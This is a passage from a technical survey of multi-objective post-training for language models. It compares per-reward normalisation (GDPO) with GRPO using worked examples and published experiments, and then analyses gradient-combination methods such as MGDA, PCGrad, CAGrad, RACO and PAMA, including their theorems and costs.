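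$$\hat A^{(i,j)}=\frac{A^{(i,j)}-\text{mean}_{\text{batch}}(A)}{\text{std}_{\text{batch}}(A)+\epsilon}$$

A reward that is the same for every output in a group adds nothing to that group's advantages. Each normalised reward averages zero within its group, so the batch mean is also zero, and the final batch normalisation only divides every advantage by the same number. Dividing stops the updates from growing as developers add rewards. When Liu and colleagues left this step out, training occasionally failed to converge.

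### What does separate normalisation preserve?

The argument for GDPO is that GRPO often gives the same advantages to groups that differ in important ways. The table shows four small groups with pass-or-fail rewards. Each reward has a weight of 1, and the GDPO column leaves out the batch step.

| Rewards | Totals | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| $r_1=(0,1)$, $r_2=(0,0)$ | 0, 1 | −0.707, 0.707 | −0.707, 0.707 |
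| $r_1=(0,1)$, $r_2=(0,1)$ | 0, 2 | −0.707, 0.707 | −1.414, 1.414 |
| $r_1=(1,1,0)$, $r_2=(0,0,1)$ | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| $r_1=(1,1,0,0)$, $r_2=(0,0,1,0)$, $r_3=(0,0,0,1)$ | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | −0.134, −0.134, 0.134, 0.134 |

Liu and colleagues use the groups with two outputs to introduce the method. With totals of 0 and 1, the better output meets one more objective than its rival. With totals of 0 and 2, it meets two more. GRPO gives both groups the same advantages, while GDPO doubles them when the difference is twice as large. (These figures use a standard deviation that divides by $G-1$. Dividing by $G$ would turn GDPO's 0.707 and 1.414 into 1 and 2.)

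However, GRPO without the division by the standard deviation also gives these groups different advantages, 0.5 and 1. For any two outputs with pass-or-fail rewards, GDPO's advantages are $\sqrt2$ times those of this simpler method, so the example is no evidence that normalising each reward separately helps.

With equal weights, the group with three outputs gives no training signal under either method, although Liu and colleagues also present it as a gain for GDPO. They point out that the outputs differ even though their total rewards are equal, and that the separately normalised rewards are not zero. The normalised values are (0.577, 0.577, −1.155) for $r_1$ and (−0.577, −0.577, 1.155) for $r_2$. These are exact opposites, so they cancel when GDPO adds them. The same happens whenever every output meets exactly one of two pass-or-fail objectives.

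The two methods do differ on the group with four outputs. Every output meets one objective, so GRPO learns nothing from the group. GDPO favours the last two outputs because each meets an objective that no other output in the group meets, and GDPO gives a pass more weight when it is rare. This is an improvement only if the developer wants to encourage the rarer qualities.

GRPO and GDPO differ in a more useful way when the weights are unequal. Suppose the weights in the three-output group are 0.51 and 0.49, so the totals are 0.51, 0.51 and 0.49. GRPO stretches this tiny gap to advantages of 0.577, 0.577 and −1.155, as if the second objective did not exist. GDPO gives 0.012, 0.012 and −0.023, which keeps the outputs nearly tied.

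Continuous rewards behave the same way. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026), an Apple study on training models to describe images, illustrates the problem with two captions whose rewards are (0.20, 0.85) and (0.82, 0.18). If a third caption scores (0.50, 0.50), the totals are 1.05, 1.00 and 1.00. GRPO turns the first caption's lead of 0.05 into advantages of 1.15, −0.58 and −0.58, while GDPO gives advantages of 0.03, 0.03 and −0.05.

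GRPO therefore gives every group with any difference in its totals a signal of the same overall size. GDPO preserves information about whether the rewards agree, because its signal is strong when they favour the same outputs and weak when they cancel. It doesn't settle a direct conflict, since the weights still determine which objective prevails, and at equal weights neither does. The batch step can also undo some of this weakening. If the rewards conflict in most groups, the standard deviation over the batch is small, and dividing by it magnifies the remaining signal.

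Liu and colleagues also measure the preserved information by counting how many distinct sets of advantages each method can produce. GDPO produces many more than GRPO, and the gap widens with more outputs or more rewards. Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation adds only a few. But more distinct values don't necessarily make a better signal, since random noise would also increase their number. For continuous rewards, Ye and colleagues prove that, with the other outputs held fixed, GRPO's advantage depends only on the total of an output's rewards, whereas the separately normalised advantage also depends on the individual rewards. GDPO still reduces each output to one number, so outputs with different rewards can still tie, as in the three-output group.

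### Weights that change from prompt to prompt

The main objection to GDPO becomes clear when we rewrite its sum. If $\mu_k^{(i)}$ and $\sigma_k^{(i)}$ are the mean and standard deviation of reward $k$ in the group for prompt $i$, then

$$A^{(i,j)}=\sum_k\frac{w_k}{\sigma_k^{(i)}}\big(r_k^{(i,j)}-\mu_k^{(i)}\big)$$

This is a weighted sum of the original rewards, but with weights of $w_k/\sigma_k^{(i)}$ instead of $w_k$. GDPO recalculates these weights for every prompt and gives an objective a larger weight when its reward varies less.

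Suppose a model writes 16 answers to a mathematics problem, of which eight are correct and 15 are within a length limit. The developer has given both objectives the same weight. The standard deviations are 0.52 for correctness and 0.25 for length, so being correct raises an answer's advantage by 1.9, while being within the limit raises it by 4.0. A short wrong answer therefore gets a higher advantage than a long correct one, whereas the two would tie under GRPO.

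With continuous rewards, the differences that GDPO magnifies may be meaningless. If a judge's scores for a set of answers range from 0.80 to 0.81, GDPO stretches them to the same spread as a correctness reward that ranges from 0 to 1. Some versions add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid division by zero, but it is usually too small to prevent this stretching.

GRPO already has a version of this problem with a single reward, because dividing by the group's standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts whose answers receive similar rewards. Liu and colleagues note that the method Dr. GRPO and the training of the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 omit this division to avoid a bias linked to question difficulty. GDPO applies the division to each reward separately, so it changes the balance between objectives as well as between prompts.

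For pass-or-fail rewards and large groups, we can write down what GDPO's training signal maximises if we ignore the batch step, the clip and the KL penalty. Let $p_k(x)$ be the probability that the policy meets objective $k$ on prompt $x$. The derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is one over the standard deviation of the reward, so the updates follow the gradient of

$$\sum_k w_k\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[2\arcsin\sqrt{p_k(x)}\Big]$$

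An ordinary weighted sum would have $p_k(x)$ in place of the arcsine. The arcsine is steepest near 0 and 1, so raising a pass rate from 98% to 99% counts about four times as much as raising it from 50% to 51%. If every output meets exactly one of two equally weighted objectives, the two arcsine terms add up to $\pi$ whatever the policy does, which is the same cancellation as in the three-output group.

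The objection is less serious for rewards without natural units, such as helpfulness and harmlessness scores. There is little reason to preserve the rate at which their raw scores trade off, so it's sensible to give each reward comparable influence. But if a developer has decided that a correct answer is worth exactly as much as a short one, GRPO preserves that trade-off within each group and GDPO does not.

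### The NVIDIA experiments

Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on using software tools, solving mathematics problems and writing code. The table gives their results for tool use and for AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition. The middle columns show performance before and after training with GRPO.

| Test | Model | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use: accuracy | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
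| Tool use: correct format | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| Tool use: accuracy | Qwen2.5-3B | 31.9% | 39.2% | 40.9% |
| Tool use: correct format | Qwen2.5-3B | 58.4% | 81.6% | 82.2% |
| AIME: accuracy | DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| AIME: answers over the length limit | DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| AIME: accuracy | DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| AIME: answers over the length limit | DeepSeek-R1-7B | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
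| AIME: accuracy | Qwen3-4B | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |
| AIME: answers over the length limit | Qwen3-4B | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

In the tool-use task, a model had to call the right program with the right inputs and put its reasoning, calls and answer in a fixed layout. The correctness reward ran from −3 to 3, and the format reward was 0 or 1. Training ran for 100 steps on 4,000 examples, with four outputs per prompt, and the results are averages over five runs. GDPO's lead in accuracy was 2.6 points for the smaller model and 1.7 for the larger one. Its lead in format was 4.3 points for the smaller model and 0.6 for the larger one.

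Liu and colleagues also trained the smaller model five times with GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. Its correctness reward rose about as high as GDPO's during training, but the format reward never improved, and none of its final outputs had the correct format. They attribute this to unstable training.

If the outputs in a group tie on correctness and differ only in format, their total rewards are close together, and GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnifies the difference. Without the division, such a group has little effect on training compared with groups whose correctness scores differ by several points. So although this magnification can be harmful when a reward is nearly constant, the model may have needed it here to learn the format at all.

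In the mathematics task, models had to answer correctly in no more than 4,000 tokens. The rewards for correctness and length were both pass-or-fail, so they had the same range. Training lasted 500 steps with 16 outputs per problem. GDPO's AIME accuracy was higher than GRPO's for all three models, but no model scored higher than before training. GDPO's main benefit was to reduce the accuracy that models lost by giving much shorter answers, and it avoided nearly all of that loss for the 1.5B model. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, though, and Liu and colleagues report repeated runs only for tool use.

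Results on the other four mathematics tests depended on the model. For the 1.5B model, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO on all four, by 0.5 to 4.5 points. For the 7B model, it was ahead on two and behind on two, with no difference larger than 0.6 points. For Qwen3-4B, it was ahead on one, behind on two and level on one.

The gains in length were more consistent, with GDPO producing fewer overlong answers than GRPO in all 15 combinations of model and test. This fits the calculation with 16 answers, because once nearly every answer is short enough, GDPO penalises the rare exception heavily. During training of the 1.5B model, both methods reached an almost perfect length reward within about 100 steps. Correctness fell at first, then recovered further with GDPO. After about 400 steps, GRPO's correctness began to decline and its longest answers grew longer, while GDPO continued to improve on both.

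Normalising each reward separately did not make the weights a reliable control. When Liu and colleagues lowered the weight on the length reward for the 7B model from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, the share of overlong AIME answers changed by at most 1.3 points under either method, and it rose clearly only at 0.25. The weights had a steadier effect when only correct answers could earn the length reward, which is a change to the reward rather than the normalisation.

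The programming experiments used the 7B model and four sets of problems. With rewards for passing tests and for length, the share of tests passed was 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points higher with GDPO than with GRPO. Adding a third reward, for code that ran without errors, shifted GDPO's advantage from the main objective to the supporting ones. Pass rates were then nearly equal, but GDPO produced fewer overlong answers and fewer errors on all four sets.

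### Tests by other groups

The clearest evidence that the order of normalisation matters comes from *Two is better than one* by Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), who trained models on mathematics problems without giving them the correct answers. One reward measured how many of the model's sampled solutions to a problem reached the same final answer. The other measured the model's confidence in each token and varied far more.

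One experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B varied only whether the rewards were normalised before or after they were added together. On GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems, accuracy peaked at 73.0% with normalising first and 69.4% with adding first. By step 280, the scores were 67.2% and 46.5%, respectively. With adding first, the confidence reward pushed on the token probabilities 10 to 20 times as strongly as the agreement reward, while with normalising first the two pushes were similar.

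This directly supports the explanation that a high-variance reward had dominated training, although each method was run only once. The runs also differed in the size of their advantages. Two uncorrelated normalised rewards with weights of 0.5 have a combined standard deviation of about 0.71, while normalising the sum always gives 1. The separately normalised run therefore received a somewhat weaker reward signal relative to its penalties for changing the policy, which could have helped keep it stable.

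Separate normalisation did not make training stable on its own. Both runs in this comparison also used KL-Cov, an extra penalty on the 2% of tokens whose probabilities are most closely tied to high advantages. Without KL-Cov, the GSM8K score of the model with separate normalisation fell from 56.6% at step 240 to 1.1% at step 260. Training on agreement alone had collapsed by step 140, so using both rewards only delayed the collapse.

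*LightningRL* (Hu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) applied the same normalisation to language models that fill in several tokens at once, with rewards for correctness and for the average number of tokens produced per pass through the network. On GSM8K, separate normalisation reduced the share of output pairs with almost identical advantages. Without it, training was noisier and slower and reached a lower peak reward.

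Their work also shows a weakness that separate normalisation doesn't remove. If every answer to a problem is wrong, the correctness reward is constant, so training encourages the faster wrong answers. Hu and colleagues therefore discarded any problem with no correct answer in the group. They also added a loss that directly raised the probability of correct answers. The final model averaged 7.32 tokens per pass with competitive accuracy, but this result reflects all these changes together.

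Ye and colleagues trained image captioning models with three rewards, each between 0 and 1, for accurate claims, coverage of a reference description and language quality. They report that normalising each reward separately worked better than GRPO. Their largest gains over the untrained models, such as 13.6 points on a test of correctness and completeness, also depend on new rewards and a length rule, so we can't tell from them how much the normalisation contributed.

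### A record of failed runs

Verma (2026) reports less favourable results in the book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. Verma trained Qwen3-4B to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The reward had five parts: overlap with the correct answer, support from the retrieved text, cost, redundancy and the number of actions. Four attempts to normalise the parts separately all did worse than a single combined reward.

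| Run | Change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| G1 | Normalised all five parts separately | Failed |
| G2 | Used rewards for search strategy | Crashed or became unstable |
| G3 | Made the strategy rewards conditional | Ran out of memory at about step 213, with no learning |
| G4 | Used a reward for gains within a budget | No learning by about step 250 |

Verma's main explanation is that the parts of the reward were correlated. A search that found good evidence usually produced a better answer but also cost more, so the normalised rewards conflicted and partly cancelled. Correlation alone would not cause this, because rewards for the answer and for its evidence should reinforce each other if they rise together. A penalty for cost would oppose them, and normalising it separately would give it as much influence as the answer reward unless the weights compensated.

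Dilution, which Verma also suggests, is therefore the more convincing explanation. When the reward has five equally weighted parts, correctness gets only a fifth of the weight. In the successful run, a model earned credit for good search behaviour only if its answer was correct, which kept correctness dominant.

These logs are weak evidence against GDPO. Verma states that the method was a separate one with the same initials, Group-Decomposed Policy Optimization, and describes no batch step like the one Liu and colleagues found important for stability. The book gives no accuracy figures for the four runs and marks the best result for G1 and G2 as "not measured". G3 ran out of memory, which is not evidence about how to normalise rewards. The successful run also used a different reward and a special clipping rule, so the normalisation was not the only difference.

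The logs are still useful because researchers seldom publish failed runs. Dilution also follows from the arithmetic of GDPO. Verma limits the conclusion to tasks like this one and says the approach may work when the rewards are independent. Testing whether dilution caused the failures would require repeating the successful run several times and changing only the normalisation.

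## Can one training step improve every objective?

GDPO normalises each reward separately but then adds the results into one advantage, so each batch still produces a single gradient. Other methods compute a gradient for each objective and compare them to look for a step direction that improves every objective. Such a direction can exist even when following the gradient of the weighted sum would make one objective worse.

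In this section, $g_i$ is the direction in which a small change to the parameters improves objective $i$ fastest. If objective $i$ has a loss $L_i$, then $g_i = -\nabla L_i$. A small step along $d$ improves objective $i$ in proportion to $g_i\cdot d$, and worsens it if $g_i\cdot d$ is negative.

### Pareto-critical points

A model is Pareto-critical if no direction $d$ has $g_i\cdot d>0$ for every objective $i$. Equivalently, there are weights $\lambda_i\geq0$ that sum to one and make $\sum_i\lambda_ig_i=0$.

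If such weights exist, then $\sum_i\lambda_i(g_i\cdot d)=0$ for every $d$, so the inner products can't all be positive. For the converse, let $d^*$ be the shortest vector in the convex hull of the gradients, which is the set of all their weighted averages. If $d^*$ is not zero, then $g_i\cdot d^*\geq\|d^*\|^2$ for every $i$, because otherwise a small move from $d^*$ towards $g_i$ would give a shorter vector. So $d^*$ improves every objective, and the model is not Pareto critical.

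A critical point of a loss is a point where its gradient is zero. Every Pareto-critical point is a critical point of the weighted sum of the losses with weights $\lambda_i$, and every critical point of a weighted sum is Pareto critical. Such a point need not be a minimum of the sum. An unsupported compromise can be a critical point of a weighted sum, even though training on that sum would tend to move the model away from it towards one of the extremes.

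### Three rules for combining gradients

Fliege and Svaiter extended gradient descent to several objectives in 2000. Jean-Antoine Désidéri later described the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which steps along the shortest vector in the convex hull:

$$d_{\text{MGDA}}=\sum_i\alpha_ig_i,\qquad \alpha=\arg\min_{\alpha_i\geq0,\ \sum_i\alpha_i=1}\Big\|\sum_i\alpha_ig_i\Big\|^2$$

Sener and Koltun brought MGDA to deep networks in *Multi-Task Learning as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2018), where the objectives were different tasks for one network.

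*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) introduced a simpler rule, PCGrad. If two gradients have a negative inner product, PCGrad removes from each the part that opposes the other, and then adds the results:

$$g_i'=g_i-\frac{g_i\cdot g_j}{\|g_j\|^2}\,g_j\qquad\text{if } g_i\cdot g_j<0$$

Conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), from *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021), starts from the average gradient $g_0$ and searches nearby for the step that does most for the worst-served objective:

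$$d_{\text{CAGrad}}=\arg\max_d\ \min_i\ g_i\cdot d\qquad\text{subject to } \|d-g_0\|\leq c\,\|g_0\|$$

The radius $c$ lies between 0 and 1, and $c=0$ gives the average gradient. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Optimization of Ensembles for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2023) points out that MGDA solves the same problem with the search region centred on zero. A developer who weights the objectives unequally can replace the average with $g_0=\sum_iw_ig_i$.

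Suppose $g_1=(1,0)$, $g_2=(-0.5,1)$ and the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The table shows the step under each rule, with PCGrad applied to the weighted gradients and a CAGrad radius of 0.4. Every step is a weighted sum of $g_1$ and $g_2$, so the last column gives the weights that would produce the same direction.

| Rule | Step | Effect on objective 1 | Effect on objective 2 | Equivalent weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
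| Weighted sum | (0.70, 0.20) | 0.70 | −0.15 | 0.80, 0.20 |
| MGDA | (0.31, 0.46) | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.54, 0.46 |
| PCGrad | (0.64, 0.52) | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.63, 0.37 |
| CAGrad | (0.57, 0.46) | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.63, 0.37 |

The weighted sum makes objective 2 worse. MGDA improves both objectives equally, but its formula doesn't include the developer's weights, so it would take the same step if the weights were 0.5 and 0.5. PCGrad and CAGrad improve both objectives and still improve objective 1 more.

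All three rules in effect change the weights for one step. In this example, any weight on objective 1 between 0.33 and 0.71 improves both objectives, and the rules move the weights into that range, except that CAGrad with a radius below about 0.18 would leave objective 2 slightly worse off. With two objectives, PCGrad never harms either to first order, but with three or more, removing the conflict between two gradients can create a conflict with another.

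### Rescaling the gradients

MGDA's equal progress becomes a weakness when one objective has almost converged, because the objective with the smallest gradient largely determines the step. Suppose objective 2's gradient shrinks to $(-0.05,0.1)$, a tenth of its earlier length. MGDA's step becomes about (0.009, 0.094), and progress on objective 1 falls from 0.31 to 0.009, although objective 1 has as much left to gain as before.

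In *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (GAPO), Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose a remedy that divides each gradient by $\|g_i\|^p$, with $p$ equal to 1 or 2, and finds the shortest vector in the convex hull of the rescaled gradients. Progress on each objective is then proportional to $\|g_i\|^p$, so objectives with larger gradients improve faster. With two objectives and $p=1$, the rescaled gradients both have length 1, so the shortest vector is always their average.

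Li and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with PPO on helpfulness and harmlessness rewards. On PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, the model scored 2.33 for helpfulness and 1.78 for harmlessness before this training. MGDA reached 7.34 and 5.94, and GAPO with $p=1$ reached 7.48 and 7.92. Both did better than Safe RLHF, which maximises helpfulness subject to a limit on harm and scored 5.02 and 1.83. The main comparison includes no fixed weighted sum, so it is more direct evidence for rescaling MGDA's gradients than for abandoning the weighted sum.

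A second version, P-GAPO, lets users set weights. It steps along $\sum_iw_ig_i/\|g_i\|$, a weighted sum of unit gradients, and no longer guarantees that every objective improves. In the example with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, its step is about (0.71, 0.18), which changes objective 2 by −0.18, slightly worse than the result from the ordinary weighted sum.

Normalising to unit length also discards information about how far each objective has to go. Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska (2026), in *MGDA-Decoupled*, use the loss for this purpose. The ratio $L_i/\|\nabla L_i\|$ is a rough estimate of the distance to the optimum if the lowest possible loss is near zero. Their method computes MGDA's coefficients from $g_i/L_i$, which favours objectives that seem further away, and applies these coefficients to the original gradients:

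$$\alpha=\arg\min_{\alpha_i\geq0,\ \sum_i\alpha_i=1}\Big\|\sum_i\alpha_i\frac{g_i}{L_i}\Big\|,\qquad d=\sum_i\alpha_ig_i$$

Because the two formulas use different gradients, the step is not guaranteed to improve every objective, although Vári-Kakas and colleagues present the method as a way to find a shared direction of improvement. If the second loss in the example is twice the first, the coefficients are 0.31 and 0.69, and the step is about (−0.03, 0.69), which makes objective 1 slightly worse.

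MGDA-Decoupled did well on a small test problem with two parameters and two losses, one far steeper than the other. It came within 0.01 of the losses' shared optimum in 265 steps, compared with 319 for the unit-length version and 1,201 for equal weights, while ordinary MGDA stalled. Because the losses share an optimum, the problem tests speed but not how a method handles a lasting trade-off.

The gains on language models were small. Vári-Kakas and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2b and Qwen2.5-0.5B on the UltraFeedback dataset, with separate DPO losses for instruction following, honesty, helpfulness and truthfulness. GPT-4o compared the outputs with the best response in the dataset, and the score was the share of wins minus the share of losses.

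MGDA-Decoupled scored higher than equal weights on all four objectives, by 0.3 to 0.7 points with Gemma and 0.3 to 1.4 points with Qwen. Vári-Kakas and colleagues interpret this to mean that the model is closer to the Pareto front, but they tested statistical significance only against the untrained models. They also note that the four objectives overlap, and that the strong KL penalty they needed for stable training pulls all the gradients in a similar direction. The difference might be larger if the objectives conflicted more.

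### RACO

MGDA and its rescaled versions choose their own trade-off. RACO, which Chen and colleagues presented at the ICML conference in 2026, uses CAGrad to keep the step close to the developer's weights. For each batch, it forms the weighted gradient $g_0=\sum_iw_ig_i$ from the gradients of its separate DPO losses. It then finds the correction weights $p$, which are non-negative and sum to one:

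$$p=\arg\min_p\ \big(G_p\cdot g_0+c\,\|g_0\|\,\|G_p\|\big),\qquad G_p=\sum_ip_ig_i$$

Ordinary CAGrad would step along $g_0+c\|g_0\|\,G_p/\|G_p\|$. Chen and colleagues found that $p$ often put most of its weight on the objective the developer cared about least. RACO therefore limits each correction weight to the developer's own weight before taking the step:

$$\tilde p_i=\min(p_i,w_i),\qquad d=g_0+c\,\|g_0\|\,\frac{\sum_i\tilde p_ig_i}{\big\|\sum_i\tilde p_ig_i\big\|}$$

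The limit has no effect if all the correction weight falls on one objective. In the two-gradient example, RACO reduces $p=(0,1)$ to $(0,0.2)$. The formula then rescales the correction to its full length, so the step is the same as it would be without the limit.

The limit does matter in an example by Chen and colleagues. The example has two prompts with two possible answers each. Its two objectives, weighted 0.05 and 0.95, prefer opposite answers to each prompt.

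| Method | Loss 1 after one step | Loss 2 after one step | Weighted loss after one step | Weighted loss after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.41 | 0.41 | 0.46 | – |
| Weighted sum | 1.47 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| CAGrad | 1.39 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| CAGrad with clipping | 1.51 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.22 |

Only unclipped CAGrad improves both objectives in the first step. Clipped CAGrad reduces the weighted loss faster but fails to improve objective 1. Its clipped correction is nearly parallel to the weighted gradient (cosine 0.98), so the step is mostly a longer weighted-sum step. After 100 steps, the ordinary weighted sum has the lowest weighted loss of the three methods.

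### What the convergence theorem guarantees

Chen and colleagues prove that RACO converges if the losses are smooth, the step size $\eta$ is small enough and $c<1$. With $L_w=\sum_iw_iL_i$ and $T$ steps,

$$\min_{0\leq t<T}\|\nabla L_w(\theta_t)\|^2\leq\frac{2L_w(\theta_0)}{\eta\,(1-c^2)\,T}$$

The gradient of the weighted loss therefore approaches zero, and any limit point is a critical point of $L_w$. Like every critical point of a weighted sum, it is also Pareto critical. But ordinary training on the weighted sum also converges to critical points of $L_w$, so RACO adds no new end points. The theory does not rule out that RACO takes a better path to those points, with fewer steps that harm an objective. This could matter in practice, because a neural network's loss may have many critical points and developers usually stop training before reaching one.

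However, the theorem does not show that RACO's path is better. Setting $c=0$ gives the bound for the ordinary weighted sum, which is tighter than the bounds for $c=0.4$ and $c=0.8$ by factors of 1.19 and 2.78. The proof also uses only the length of the correction. Since the correction is shorter than $g_0$, it can't cancel $g_0$, and the weighted loss keeps falling. A correction of the same length in a random direction would have the same guarantee.

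With two objectives, a second theorem gives clipped CAGrad a stronger guarantee than unclipped CAGrad on how much each step reduces the weighted loss. By this measure, the best correction points exactly along $g_0$, which would make RACO an ordinary weighted step of greater length. The theorem therefore explains why clipping speeds up CAGrad, but not why CAGrad would be preferable to the weighted sum.

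### RACO's experiments

Chen and colleagues tested RACO on summarisation with Qwen3-4B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and on helpfulness and harmlessness with instruction-trained and base versions of Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B. They trained all the parameters on eight H200 GPUs, at five weightings from 0.2 to 0.8. They compared RACO with two other methods. DPO Loss Weight minimises the weighted sum of the same losses, so it is RACO without the correction. AMoPO adjusts the balance between objectives using the model's confidence in its outputs.

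For summary quality and conciseness, they measured how strongly each model favoured the preferred summary in 2,000 held-out pairs:

$$m_i=\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma\big(\log\pi_\theta(y_i^+\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_i^-\mid x)\big)\big]$$

When the two objectives had unequal weights on Qwen3-4B, the competing methods generally improved the more heavily weighted one at the expense of the other, while RACO improved both. RACO also had the outermost Pareto front on both models.

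This result is weaker evidence about resolving conflict than it seems. In the 60% of pairs with opposite labels, the scores for quality and conciseness always add up to 1, because $\sigma(z)+\sigma(-z)=1$, so no training method can raise both. The outer front must therefore come from the pairs on which the labels agree, which RACO may have learned better.

Tests on newly written outputs avoid this problem. Chen and colleagues had separate scoring models rate summaries of 2,000 Reddit posts for quality and faithfulness. RACO again had the better front on both models, especially at weights of 0.8 and 0.2. On the safety prompts, it had the better front for all four models.

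GPT-5.1 also compared the safety answers directly, with instructions to put harmlessness first. With a helpfulness weight of 0.8, RACO won 53% to 77% of comparisons against each rival. At weights of 0.2 and 0.5, however, its win rate fell below 50% in six matchups, to as low as 43.4%. All six used Qwen3-4B-Base or Gemma3-4B-Instruct.

Chen and colleagues explain that RACO gave up a little harmlessness for a large gain in helpfulness, which a judge focused on harmlessness would not reward. But a developer who sets the helpfulness weight to 0.2 also wants mostly harmlessness, so the judge's priorities are close to the developer's. RACO's correction pulls the model towards the objective with less weight. This helps RACO with the judge when harmlessness has the lower weight, and can hurt it when helpfulness does.

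Most of these differences are also uncertain. The published percentages are all multiples of 1/166, which suggests that each comparison used 166 judgements, or 83 with ties counted as half. With 166 judgements, a win rate between about 42% and 58% is hard to distinguish from 50%. At least ten of the wins fall outside this range, but none of the six losses do.

Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B with and without clipping. At weights of 0.8 and 0.2, unclipped CAGrad put a large correction weight on the second objective, and clipping improved the final scores on both objectives. Clipping made little difference at equal weights, where it rarely took effect. Chen and colleagues had to tune the radius too, using 0.4 for the Qwen and Llama instruction models, 0.7 for the Gemma instruction model and 0.8 for the base models. Between 0.35 and 0.45, a larger radius slightly improved summary quality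 on Qwen3 but made the summaries longer.

### From the chosen direction to the actual step

The guarantees in this section assume exact gradients and very small steps. In practice, trainers estimate each gradient from a small batch. With a fixed weighted sum, the noise averages out over many batches. MGDA's coefficients, however, depend on the noisy gradients, so the average of many MGDA steps differs from the step that exact gradients would give. *Three-Way Trade-Off in Multi-Objective Learning* (2023) describes this bias. RACO's correction weights also depend on noisy gradients, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not cover training on small batches.

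Adam, a standard optimiser, then changes the direction again by dividing each parameter's update by a running estimate of the size of its gradient. On the first update, this leaves only the sign of each parameter's step. All four steps in the two-gradient table would become (1, 1), which improves both objectives, so the choice of rule would not affect that update. Later updates keep more of the difference between the rules, but Adam can still turn a step that helps every objective into one that harms some.

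Gradients still often conflict during training. *CORD* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained language models to complete household and shopping tasks using a task reward and imitation of a teacher, a copy of the model that received extra hints. In one record of shopping runs, the gradients of these two objectives had a negative inner product in 48.2% of batches.

CORD leaves one gradient intact and removes the opposing part of the other, so the result depends on which gradient it protects. In the two-gradient example, protecting objective 1 gives a step of (0.8, 0.2), which lowers objective 2 by 0.20 and is worse for that objective than the weighted sum. Protecting objective 2 gives (0.54, 0.52), which improves both. Yu and colleagues protected the task reward in their main tests. When they added CORD to three existing training methods, success on household tasks rose by 1.5, 3.9 and 15.9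 percentage points. On shopping tasks, it rose by 3.6 and 3.9 points for two of the methods and fell by 0.3 for the other. Each result comes from a single training run.

### Memory and computing time

Storing the gradients is usually the main burden. A gradient contains one number for every parameter, so a model with 7 billion parameters needs 14 GB per objective at two bytes per number. To save memory, Li and colleagues used only the gradients of the model's last layer. Any guarantee of improvement then covers only changes to that layer.

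The extra computing time for separate gradients depends on the data. If each objective has its own examples, separate gradients add little work, because a weighted sum also has to process all the examples. If all the rewards score the same outputs, a weighted sum needs one backward pass (the computation that produces a gradient), while separate gradients normally need one per objective.

Choosing the direction takes little computation once the gradients are available. With two objectives, RACO computes three inner products and solves a quadratic equation. Vári-Kakas and colleagues found the equivalent overhead negligible with four objectives, although the number of inner products grows with the square of the number of objectives. Sener and Koltun minimised an upper bound on MGDA's objective, which requires only one backward pass through the whole network instead of a separate pass for each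 objective.

He and Maghsudi (2025), in *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, avoid separate gradients altogether. Their method, PAMA, uses the fact that all the rewards score the same output. For a single token, PPO's gradient for objective $i$ is the advantage $A_i$ multiplied by a vector that is the same for every objective. PAMA therefore applies MGDA's rule to the advantages, which are single numbers:

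$$\min_{\alpha_i\geq0,\ \sum_i\alpha_i=1}\Big(\sum_i\alpha_iA_i\Big)^2$$

If all the advantages are positive, the best weighting puts all the weight on the smallest. If they have different signs, their weighted sum can be zero. PAMA also sets negative advantages to zero beforehand, so an output with advantages of 2 and 0.5 gets a signal of 0.5, while one with advantages of 1.5 and −1 gets none. When PAMA is applied token by token, it learns only from outputs that are better than expected on every objective.

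This is a sensible way to favour compromises, but it differs from MGDA in more than the computation it needs. MGDA computes one set of coefficients for the whole gradient, and can trade a loss on one output for a gain on another. He and Maghsudi prove that PAMA converges to a Pareto-critical point, and they treat a zero solution as a sign that training has reached one, but a zero for one token shows only that the output did poorly on some objective. Their proof leaves out the average over outputs, where this difference matters. Removing the negative advantages also changes the gradients, so a critical point of the modified losses may not be a critical point for the average rewards.

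He and Maghsudi estimate that, with ten objectives and ten billion parameters, MGDA would need about $10^{12}$ operations and PAMA would need ten. But one training pass over 10,000 tokens with a model of that size takes several hundred times as many operations as their estimate for MGDA. Memory is the more serious obstacle, because MGDA's ten gradients, one for each objective, would occupy 200 GB.

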